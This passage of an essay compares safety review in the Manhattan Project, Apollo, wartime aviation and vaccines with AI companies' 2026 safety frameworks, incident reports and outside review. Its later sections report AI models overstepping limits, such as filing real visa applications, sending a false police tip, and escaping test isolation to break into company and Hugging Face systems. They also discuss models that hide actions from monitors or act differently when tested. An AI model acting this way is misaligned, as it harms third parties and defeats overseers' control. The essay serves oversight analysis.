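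The reaction dies out if the ratio of energy loss to energy gain is above 1. The density of the air hardly affects this ratio, because compressing the air raises gain and loss by about the same proportion. Temperature has a large effect, because fusion speeds up much faster than radiation as the air gets hotter. The three men made what they called "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen would react, so that any error was likely to overstate the danger.

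Even so, the factor never fell below 1. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a passage from the report that puts its lowest value at about 1.6, at a temperature of roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb gets. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a further argument that a bomb able to heat enough air to such a temperature would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that in so large a fireball the electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light.

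The Manhattan Project's physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but their safety review had weaknesses. Earlier calculations had satisfied the project's leaders before the Trinity test, but LA-602, a report on the question, dates from 1946, a year after the first atomic explosions. LA-602 still called for more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Nobody without clearance could check the report until the government declassified it in 1973.

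In 1954 the laboratory got an important calculation wrong. Its Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. An error of that size in the wrong direction would have exceeded a margin of 1.6, but the thousandfold gap in temperature gave much better protection.

### Telling Oak Ridge what it was storing

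The best-known case of a reviewer overcoming secrecy comes mainly from an anecdote told decades later by Richard Feynman, who was a young theorist at Los Alamos during the war. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist visiting Oak Ridge, saw workers moving uranium dissolved in water and realized that the plant's managers had missed a danger. They knew roughly how much enriched uranium would make a bomb, but a far smaller amount could start a chain reaction in a wet tank, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. The reaction could have killed everyone nearby and contaminated the plant, though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

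Los Alamos calculated how much uranium was safe at each stage of the process and sent Feynman to explain the limits. He told the officers that his laboratory could not take responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. A colonel thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Engineers then changed how they stored the uranium and redesigned parts of the plant.

The discovery depended on luck because the Army had no procedure for finding dangers caused by secrecy. The Manhattan District admits that its safety staff could not share information about special problems widely among the sites and relied on personal visits instead.

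### Limits on radiation

The Manhattan Project took its radiation limits from earlier work. In the 1910s and 1920s, women who painted watch dials with radium swallowed it when they used their lips to shape their brushes to a point, and some died. By 1941, American experts had set limits for X-rays and for radium in the body. The project adopted the existing limit of 0.1 roentgen (a unit of exposure to X-rays and gamma rays) a day.

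In Chicago, a Health Division under the physician Robert Stone began turning the limits into working rules in 1942. Staff covered the laboratory floors with linoleum, wore filter masks and gloves to handle plutonium, and could not eat where they worked. By 1944 they also swabbed workers' noses for plutonium dust. A swab reading of 100 counts a minute was evidence that the worker had inhaled plutonium.

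Groves created a separate Medical Section, run by Stafford Warren, a doctor with industrial experience. According to the Nuclear Museum, this ensured that the section's military staff answered to Groves, but relations between the section and Stone's division soon became strained. Warren thought that normal industrial practice was good enough and that stricter rules should wait for proof of clear harm that appeared quickly. That approach works for burns but not for cancers, which can take decades to appear.

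The limits gave doctors a definite number to defend, which researchers outside the project had chosen before the race began. The limits protected many workers from the doses that had killed the dial painters. It is harder to show that they ever delayed the bomb, so they don't clearly pass the test for a safeguard that survived.

### Risks to people outside the decision

Compton had planned to build the first reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but a labour dispute delayed construction. In November 1942 he let Fermi build it under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of the city. Compton did not ask the university's president, because he expected a refusal and believed it would be wrong. Fermi had good reasons to be confident, since a small share of the neutrons from fission appear seconds late, which gives operators time to control the reaction, and he raised the power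 in careful steps. The experiment went well. But only people who wanted the result had judged the risk, and in the same weeks Groves and Du Pont were rejecting a site 20 miles from a much smaller city.

In 1944, officers asked ten enlisted men at Oak Ridge to volunteer for dangerous work on an untried process. The men had little information about it, but none declined. They went to Philadelphia, to the Navy's pilot plant for liquid thermal diffusion. On 2 September a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded there and broke nearby steam pipes, and the gas and steam formed a scalding cloud of acid. Two chemists, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, died, but the larger plant at Oak Ridge still went ahead. One of the soldiers, John Hoffman, dragged the victims out and received a medal, which he could not mention until 1946 because of secrecy. Y-12's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013)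 records that the Navy honoured Bragg only in 1993, after a survivor and Bragg's brother campaigned for it.

The planners of the Trinity test in July 1945 knew about the danger of fallout. They had monitors in the field and soldiers with trucks ready to evacuate nearby ranches, and they postponed the explosion by 90 minutes because of rain. But they did not warn the residents, and they had set the date to suit President Truman's meeting with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, although the project's meteorologist preferred later in the week. Monitors measured 20 roentgens in a canyon 20 miles from the explosion, according to the physicist Sidney Perkowitz. A worker at the project's daily limit would have taken 200 days to receive that much. Nobody evacuated the families who lived near the canyon. Five days after the test, Warren advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with no inhabitants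 within 150 miles.

The plutonium injections came from the safety program itself. Doctors could measure plutonium in workers' urine but did not know how much remained in the body, and animal data disagreed. On 29 March 1945 Oppenheimer sent Warren a record of discussions about the medical research, according to the notes in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*. On 10 April doctors at Oak Ridge injected plutonium into Ebb Cade, a construction worker in hospital after a car accident. By July 1947 doctors in four cities had injected 18 patients. A presidential committee found in 1995 that, with one exception, the records suggest nobody had told the patients they were in an experiment that would not help them. The results helped set limits to protect plutonium workers, but no one in the chain of command represented the patients.

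Two physicists at Los Alamos died in accidents after the race to build the bomb was over. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a ball of plutonium to see how close it came to a chain reaction. He dropped one on it, received a huge dose of radiation and died 25 days later. The laboratory tightened its rules, but in May 1946 Louis Slotin lowered a metal shell over the same plutonium by hand, using only a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. Los Alamos did not stop doing such experiments by hand until after this second accident, when it moved the operators to a safe distance.

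Slotin understood the physics as well as anyone, and Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would not last a year if he kept working that way. Habits that people form under time pressure can persist after the pressure ends.

### Which hazards got a serious review

In the summer of 1944 the project's leaders quickly accepted bad news about the bomb itself. *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones 1985), describes how tests at Los Alamos found an unwanted form of plutonium whose stray neutrons would have set off the planned gun-type plutonium bomb too early, wasting most of its power. Oppenheimer told Conant in early July. The leaders met in Chicago on July 17 and stopped work on that design at once, though they did not yet know whether the alternative, squeezing the plutonium with explosives, would work. The review concerned performance rather than safety, but it helps explain why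 some dangers received the same attention and others did not.

| Problem | Could it have held up the bomb? | Could experts calculate or measure it beforehand? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon at Hanford | Yes | Not in time | Spare capacity solved it |
| Impure plutonium | Yes | Yes | Leaders dropped the design |
| Burning atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Physicists ruled it out |
| Uranium storage at Oak Ridge | Yes | Yes | Engineers changed the plant |
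| Chicago reactor | Yes | Mostly | Careful physics, no outside consent |
| Philadelphia explosion | Only slightly | Partly | Two deaths |
| Trinity fallout | No | Roughly | No warning to residents |
| Plutonium injections | No | – | No consent from most patients |
| Critical experiments by hand | No, the war was over | Yes | Two deaths |

The second column predicts the result better than the third. Los Alamos could calculate accurately how much plutonium would start a chain reaction, yet two of its physicists died doing criticality experiments by hand. Nobody predicted the xenon problem, but the project survived it because Du Pont had allowed for unexpected problems in general. Internal review worked best when the danger also threatened the schedule, and worst when the harm fell on patients, ranchers or a few soldiers and the bomb could go ahead regardless.

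Nine problems, chosen partly because they are famous, can't establish a rule. The radiation limits are a partial exception. Managers kept to them at some inconvenience, even though a worker's future cancer would not have delayed the project. It helped that an outside standard already existed.

### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies now publish safety frameworks, in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and add precautions when a model or a trend reaches a stated threshold. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a threshold has been reached.

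One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's policy gives two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still more acceleration. The rule applies when Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

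Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In August 2026, it estimated in its risk report that the acceleration was below a factor of two. On 26 October, it warned investors in a filing for its share sale that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

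Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for test scores to show a faster trend, because by then the research behind that trend is finished. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't judge the forecast.

Anthropic's plan for this stage is to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also promises ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and reports that outsiders will review. None of these steps would by itself stop or slow the development of new models. The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

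The threshold differs from the dangers that the Manhattan Project handled well. Xenon would have stopped production, so everyone wanted to find it, but faster AI research is the company's goal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic tells investors it would lose to its rivals without it. A reviewer who finds that the company has crossed the threshold is therefore reporting a commercial success as well as a danger.

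A less prominent failure fits the same pattern. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to catch requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Customers notice at once when a model stops answering, but they don't complain when a filter lets too much through. However, Anthropic found the gap itself and made it public, which the Manhattan Project rarely did with its mistakes.

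### Outside readers without a veto

Anthropic has let METR, the nonprofit that estimated how fast the company's research is accelerating, read private versions of its risk reports. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

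METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that it had not. If it had, 118 days passed before the company declared it.

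The private report was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private report as saying "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the report's figures, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The physicists of LA-602 could say which way their assumptions erred, and their fireball would have had to be a thousand times hotter to reach the worst case. Anthropic's estimate was only 1.5% below the threshold, and METR's results varied far more than that from one method to another. Crossing an early-warning threshold is not a catastrophe, but a margin so much smaller than the uncertainty can't show whether a company has crossed it.

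The terms of outside review improved during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage, though the company removed nothing. Two weeks later METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted its findings, and it did so. This is far more than the Army allowed a state labour inspector in 1943. But METR can only publish. It can't require a margin like Du Pont's 504 extra tubes, and a company that chose to add such a margin would have to worry about rivals, which Du Pont did not.

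Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to keep the company to its public mission. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

### Leaving in protest

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, put his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing makes clear that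 the company won't slow down alone.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's departure is especially informative because he knew how the company turned its test results into public reassurance. But a resignation can't show whether a particular model was unsafe, and news reports rarely cover employees who stay because they are satisfied with a company's reviews.

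Rotblat's resignation in 1944 had no visible effect on the bomb, partly because he could not explain it in public. Coxon and Robinson were able to explain their departures publicly, which makes resigning a stronger protest now than it was then. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged everyone at the leading companies who puts safety first to leave. If they did, the companies would have fewer people who could spot a hazard like the wet uranium at Oak Ridge, which Segrè recognized only because he was there and understood what he saw.

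## Inspection and accident investigation in radar, aircraft and Apollo

When reviewers miss a hazard, the first accident can still lead to better protection later if someone investigates it and can delay work until engineers have dealt with the cause. This happened in radar, aircraft production and Apollo, but the work slowed by very different amounts. British air defence did not stop, output at an American engine plant fell to half of what was planned, and NASA flew no astronauts for 623 days.

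### A false raid over Essex

At 6:15 a.m. on 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, the new radar chain wrongly showed unidentified aircraft approaching the Essex coast from the east. The coastal stations detected aircraft both inland and out at sea, and relied on extra equipment to tell the two apart. That equipment had developed a fault, so British planes over land looked like a raid coming in from the sea. Fighters that took off to meet the supposed raid could appear on the screens as more raiders.

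In the confusion, Spitfires shot down two British Hurricanes and killed one of their pilots, the first British fighter pilot to die in the war. A court martial later acquitted the Spitfire pilots. The episode became known as the Battle of Barking Creek.

Fighter Command had to find and fix the fault while the warning system was running, because German bombers might have come at any hour. The accident made it more urgent to fit aircraft with IFF (identification friend or foe), a device that strengthened a plane's radar echo so that its blip on the screen grew longer. The first version needed constant adjustment and worked only about half the time. A better one did not come into wide use until late 1940, as the Battle of Britain was ending. During the battle, controllers mostly tracked their own fighters by having ground stations locate a tone that the planes' radios sent out at intervals.

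This accident was easy to learn from because everyone involved was on the same side, and the controllers could compare what they had seen on their screens with what the pilots had met in the air. The remedy still took about a year, even in wartime and with a prototype available.

### Flying accidents in the United States

American pilots had so many accidents that the Army Air Forces could study them statistically. The figures below come from a wartime digest in the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Summaries for 1945-2005* (2011) and cover only the continental United States, so they leave out combat.

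| Year | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 flying hours | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 10,090 | 71 | 2,384 | 17 |
| 1943 | 20,390 | 64 | 5,603 | 17 |
| 1944 | 16,128 | 45 | 4,973 | 14 |
| January–August 1945 | 5,702 | 43 | 1,865 | 14 |

The death toll, including December 1941, was 14,903. The worst month was August 1943, when 590 people died, or 19 a day. *Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945* (Mireles, 2024) counts more than 7,100 aircraft lost in accidents at home, compared with just over 4,500 lost in combat against Japan. The official digest lists almost twice as many wrecked aircraft as Mireles, perhaps because Mireles concentrates on fatal accidents.

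The rapid expansion made flying more dangerous at first. The accident rate rose from 51 per 100,000 flying hours in the year to June 1940 to 74 two years later. Time's *Army & Navy* reported that 13 of every 1,000 student pilots had died in training before the war, and 20 of every 1,000 since it began. But from 1942 the accident rate fell steadily even while the number of accidents doubled, so the number of crashes in 1943 was, by itself, a misleading measure of safety.

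Individual models became safer, so a shift towards safer aircraft explains at most part of the fall. The B-26, a fast bomber, went from 162 accidents per 100,000 hours in 1942 to 31 in 1945, and the P-40 fighter from 507 to 115. According to Aircrew Remembered, a website about wartime aircrews, the accidents led the Army to drastically change how it chose and trained its cadets. Mechanics and instructors also got to know each model better, and the totals can't separate the two effects. Deaths per hour fell less than accidents did, because the average fatal accident killed 2.1 people in 1942 and 2.7 in 1945. This rise was probably because more of the flying was in bombers with large crews.

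Commanders could ground a unit or a type of aircraft, but no crash was serious enough to stop the whole training program. This let the Army keep flying while it learned, and also let it tolerate an average of about 440 deaths a month through 1943 and 1944.

The B-29 bomber program came closer to stopping. On 18 February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle. The crash killed all 11 people on board, including Boeing's chief test pilot, Edmund Allen, and about 20 people on the ground, most of them in a meat-packing plant. The third prototype did not fly until June, but the factories kept preparing to mass-produce the plane. Engine fires remained a problem after the B-29 entered service.

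Tillman (2011), an aviation writer, says the B-29 was needed too urgently to be grounded for safety reasons. The first B-29 wing wanted crews with 400 hours' experience in multi-engine planes, but there weren't enough such pilots. Official figures show 461 deaths in B-29 accidents in the United States, or roughly 68 per 100,000 flying hours, about double the rate for the older B-17. The B-29's accident rate fell from 59 in 1944 to 34 in 1945. The Army was learning from the accidents while it kept flying the plane.

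### Engines at Lockland

The Wright Aeronautical plant at Lockland, Ohio, part of the Curtiss-Wright company, made engines for the B-25 bomber and for naval aircraft. The Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) explains that the plant had an "A" rating from the Army. This made the company mainly responsible for inspecting its own engines, while a small Army staff made spot checks. The plant earned the rating under a very capable chief inspector and kept it when that inspector left soon afterwards.

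In January 1943 some Army inspectors complained to Harry Truman's Senate committee, which investigated war production, that they were under pressure to let bad parts through. A U.S. Senate history of the committee quotes one who had objected to rough bearings and was told that "during war time we couldn't be too choosey". HistoryNet describes other Army inspectors at the plant who were also encouraged to ignore proper procedures. According to Time's *Truman v. a Giant*, the company and the Army Air Forces looked into the complaints for months and found little wrong. The committee then took 1,300 pages of testimony and accused the company of falsifying tests, destroying records and forging inspection reports.

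The Army moved quickly once the hearings began. Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war for air, sent a team to the plant on 9 April. By 17 April the team had found "unsafe material" in finished engines ready to ship, and on 22 April the Army cut the plant's rating to B. The Army also made the company run each new engine twice as long before delivery, and ordered a search for all the engines it had received in the three months before 17 March. When inspectors rechecked the spare parts, they usually found that about 30% were outside the tolerances on the drawings.

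Output fell sharply. Lockland built 1,481 engines in April instead of the planned 1,800, and 829 in May instead of 1,700. The missing 1,190 engines would have been enough for almost 600 B-25s. Later in 1943 Time reported that production had fallen 85% from its March peak, amid rumours that the committee had frightened inspectors all over the industry. The Army insisted that its standards had not changed, and one of its officers at the plant accused the company of stalling. The Navy's aircraft bureau agreed that Lockland had to correct the irregularities, but thought the loss of engines was out of proportion to them.

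The Army later checked how the suspect engines had performed. Those built between 18 January and 18 April 1943 had flown for an average of 669 hours. The Air Technical Service Command's history describes their performance as satisfactory and attributes no deaths to them. This is evidence for the Navy's view, but a few engines could have failed early without changing the average much. The Army had also ordered inspections of many of these engines after the scandal broke, which may partly explain their good service. The officers who judged the engines satisfactory belonged to the same organization that had supervised the plant.

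Time also reported that the company denied knowingly selling defective engines and that Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, played the matter down. The Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its officers anyway.

The inspection at Lockland counts as a safeguard that survived, because it deprived the Army of engines it badly wanted. But the safeguard had failed inside the Army and worked again only when inspectors went to an outside body. AI companies are a close parallel, since they also run most of their own safety tests. The Army had based its judgment of Lockland on a man who no longer worked there, and outsiders who trusted OpenAI's safety reports because of David Robinson now have a similar problem.

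### The Apollo fire

Thirteen months before three astronauts died in an Apollo spacecraft, NASA had a detailed warning about its builder, North American Aviation. Late in 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, led a review of the company, which was behind schedule, over budget and doing poor work. He gave the company a harsh point-by-point critique on 19 December. NASA did not tell its oversight committees in Congress about the review, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968).

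On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were inside their spacecraft at Cape Kennedy, rehearsing a launch planned for the following month. Pure oxygen filled the sealed cabin at slightly above normal air pressure. At 6:31 pm the crew reported a fire. Less than 15 seconds later the pressure burst the cabin, and the men soon lost consciousness from the toxic gases. The hatch opened inwards, so nobody could move it against the pressure, and even in normal conditions it took at least 90 seconds to remove. Rescuers needed almost five minutes to open it, and the first firemen took nearly nine minutes to arrive.

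James Webb, the head of NASA, appointed a review board that same day. Six of its eight members worked for NASA, and *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, says many reporters expected the full story never to come out. The board was much tougher than they had predicted. It set up 21 panels and reported on 5 April, 68 days after the fire.

The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* put the most likely start of the fire at an electrical arc near the cabin floor, but the board never identified the source for certain. It could still explain why the astronauts died: the cabin contained a lot of flammable material, the oxygen made any fire spread very fast, and there was no quick way out. Investigators set fire to a full-size copy of the spacecraft and got much the same result. The board also found bad wiring, leaking coolant and poor record-keeping. The contractor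 had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still undone, and staff received 209 pages of revised test instructions the evening before the test.

Nobody had classified the test as hazardous, because engineers associated danger mainly with fuel and the rocket under the spacecraft was empty. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, notes that staff therefore did not take the site's usual precautions for dangerous tests. NASA had funded research on oxygen fires, and such fires had already happened elsewhere. But the Mercury and Gemini programs had used pure oxygen for years without disaster, and the senators concluded that this success had made people complacent.

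NASA had also relied too heavily on one line of defence. A fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, and officials believed they had eliminated every spark. They decided against a quick-opening hatch because they worried it might open by accident in space, and left out a fire extinguisher because its fumes could poison the crew. Both choices were reasonable if there could be no fire, but they made the fire that broke out much deadlier.

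NASA changed its organization as well as the spacecraft. Engineers designed a hatch that opened quickly and removed most of the flammable material. NASA classified all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous and created a flight safety office separate from the managers who ran the flights. It also promised not to fly a crew until the astronauts were completely satisfied. Congress ordered NASA to appoint an Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could examine the agency's plans and warn about hazards but could not stop a launch.

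Apollo 7, the next crewed flight, launched on 11 October 1968, 623 days after the fire. In May 1967 NASA had expected it to launch in about March 1968, but redesigning the spacecraft was a much larger job than first thought. NASA put the extra cost at $472 million, about 2% of the program's estimated total.

The halt covered only flights with astronauts, and NASA kept testing rockets without them, including the first Saturn V in November 1967. This is one reason NASA still met Kennedy's deadline, even though the pause took up about a fifth of the time between his speech and the Moon landing. The pause also gave engineers time to make improvements they had already wanted. Webb told the senators that some of the changes used knowledge NASA had before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule".

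Congress found out about the Phillips review only because of the fire. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such report, and the senators eventually got a copy from an unofficial source. NASA insisted that the problems Phillips had found did not cause the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy did not claim a causal link, but they pointed out that the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during his inspection, and that nobody knew exactly where the fire had started. They were more disturbed that, without the disaster, the shortcomings might never have become known.

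### When an accident can teach

| Case | Deaths | Halt | Who could order it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking Creek, 1939 | 1 | None | Fighter Command | Faster work on identifying friendly aircraft |
| US flying accidents, December 1941 to August 1945 | 14,903 | None for the whole program | Army Air Forces, for a unit or aircraft type | Selection and training of pilots |
| B-29 prototype, 1943 | About 30 | About 4 months until the third prototype flew | Army Air Forces | Work on engine fires, with limited success |
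| Lockland engines, 1943 | None established | No full stop, but May output was half of the plan | Army, after Senate hearings | Stricter inspection by the Army |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | 3 | 623 days without a crewed flight | NASA, or Congress by withholding money | Spacecraft design, test rules and a safety panel |

The investigations worked when the accident was visible, the program could survive it, and investigators could trace its cause. Nobody could hide the deaths of three famous astronauts. The defective parts at Lockland were much easier to miss because most of the engines worked well enough, and the Army acted only after its own inspectors had spoken out.

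NASA never found the source of the spark, but it knew enough about the cause to remove the other things the fire had needed. If investigators had insisted on finding the exact wire, they might have spent years searching while the cabin stayed as flammable as before.

A program also needs enough room in its schedule for a halt. NASA could stop for 20 months because the fire broke out almost three years before Kennedy's deadline. A halt of that length would have defeated the purpose of Operation Warp Speed. How long a halt people will accept depends on what they think they will lose by waiting, and fear of a rival makes that loss seem larger.

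### AI's incident reports

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

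In July another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. After its investigation, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like NASA's partial halts, this stopped the step that had gone wrong while the rest of the work continued.

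OpenAI had a more serious incident while testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In September, Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026) reported that the company had revealed six more incidents. Later that month, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) described investigations on a far larger scale.

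Such totals are hard to interpret without a measure of activity, such as flying hours, to divide them by. A rise could mean that models are behaving worse, that people are using them more, or that companies are searching their records more carefully. The Army could see that flying was becoming safer in 1943, although crashes had doubled, because it knew how many hours its pilots had flown. AI companies could calculate a similar rate from the number of tasks their models perform or the hours they run. They would also have to agree on what counts as an incident.

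Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require these reports within 72 hours. Both periods start when a company learns of the incident, so a shorter deadline would not have helped the police in Philadelphia if Anthropic spent most of those two months unaware of the tip. California's definition mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that points to catastrophic risk, so the false tip and the visa applications would probably not qualify. The state laws are better suited to reporting something like the Apollo fire than the small faults that came before it.

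The federal system could cover more. According to Stan, a senior defence official, Emil Michael, is designing a process for Trump's task force that should give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and other problems. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The day after the task force first met, three federal agencies published advice on preparing for incidents during AI training, but Hoefer notes that following it is voluntary.

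Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit penalties for companies that report critical incidents. That could reveal faults that companies would otherwise keep quiet about. But leniency would do little good if nobody could check what a company had left out. At Lockland, the company inspected its own work, and the Army got engines fixed only after it took back some of the responsibility for inspection.

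People also disagree about what caused the AI incidents. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the companies built faulty test environments, not that models outsmarted their keepers, and that following cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented the faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* partly supports this. When the company searched the records of recent tests, it found mistakes in how staff had set up its sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model. Models had made use of some of these mistakes, but had not compromised any outside system.

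If Thallam's explanation is right, these accidents can be traced and are fairly easy to fix. But the model's tendency to look for a real website when the practice one fails is also part of the cause, as the oxygen was in the Apollo 1 fire. A company that relied only on perfect sandboxes would repeat NASA's mistake of trying to eliminate every spark. Anthropic has added a second defence, a program that watches for models probing or escaping a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person.

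Investigators of AI incidents can run the same model through the same task thousands of times. That is a big advantage over the Apollo investigation, in which NASA had to build and burn a copy of a spacecraft. The advantage shrinks if a model behaves differently once it recognizes a test.

### Failures that might leave no chance to learn

All of this depends on people still being able to investigate after an accident. Apollo was able to continue after losing a crew. But if a highly capable AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped someone start an exceptionally deadly epidemic, people might have no chance to find the cause and resume work more safely. Safeguards against dangers that could destroy a society therefore have to work before the first accident.

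The usual reply is that smaller incidents will come first, and the events of 2026 fit it well. Models got out of test environments and acted on real systems while the damage was still small, and companies responded by adding monitors and cutting off internet access. The same weakness in a much more capable model might have caused far more damage.

But smaller incidents help only if people take them seriously. In Apollo, neither the earlier oxygen fires nor Phillips's criticism led anyone to classify the test as hazardous. Companies could likewise conclude from dozens of harmless AI incidents that such incidents are not dangerous.

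The next accident may also differ from the earlier ones. The models in the visa and police cases left records that Anthropic could search, and there is no sign that they tried to hide their actions. A model that did hide its actions would not appear in the reports meant to warn of it. A fall in reported incidents would then be reassuring only if outsiders had another way to check that the monitors still worked.

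## An independent regulator: vaccines in 2020 and AI testing now

A regulator that can refuse a product may catch a danger before the first accident. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had that power over every COVID-19 vaccine, although it belonged to the same health department that helped run Operation Warp Speed. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, but the FDA required safety data that could not arrive until after the vote. In March, however, the FDA had authorized a malaria drug for COVID-19 patients on very weak evidence, and it had to revoke the authorization 79 days later.

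### Which steps changed

| Step | Ordinary sequence | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | Months or years | Days, for Moderna, after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence | Shortened |
| Animal tests | Finished before human trials | Some ran alongside the first human trials | Overlapped |
| Small human trials (phases 1 and 2) | One after another, with gaps for analysis | Companies merged phases or started one before the last had ended | Overlapped |
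| Large trial against a placebo (phase 3) | Thousands to tens of thousands of people | At least 30,000 people for each leading vaccine | Unchanged |
| Follow-up before a decision | Usually six months or more | A median of two months | Shortened |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | Before the results | Overlapped |
| Rules for laboratories, trials and factories | Apply in full | Applied in full | Unchanged |
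| FDA review | About 8 to 12 months | 21 days for Pfizer, 18 for Moderna | Shortened |
| Full licence before public use | Required | Pfizer's came 255 days after its emergency authorization | Skipped at first |
| Monitoring after release | Continues for years | Continued, with extra systems | Unchanged |

Most of the overlap did not reduce the evidence that reviewers saw. Companies normally wait between phases because each phase is expensive and the previous one may have failed, but public money removed much of that reason to wait. Mondaq's *FDA Issues New Guidance to Developers of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains that companies could run their phases together if they sent the FDA a summary of the data at each milestone and got its agreement before continuing. The agency also wanted safety data on as many people as for any other vaccine, typically at least 3,000.

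The main loss of evidence came from the shorter follow-up, because two months of data can't show how long protection lasts or reveal a side effect that takes a year to appear.

### Fifty percent

On 30 June 2020 the FDA told companies how well a vaccine would have to work. Fox (2020), in *Coronavirus vaccines need to have 50% efficacy or better*, quotes the rule that the main estimate from a placebo-controlled trial "should be at least 50%". Efficacy compares how often people fall ill in the two halves of a trial:

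efficacy = 1 − (share of the vaccinated group who fall ill ÷ share of the placebo group who fall ill)

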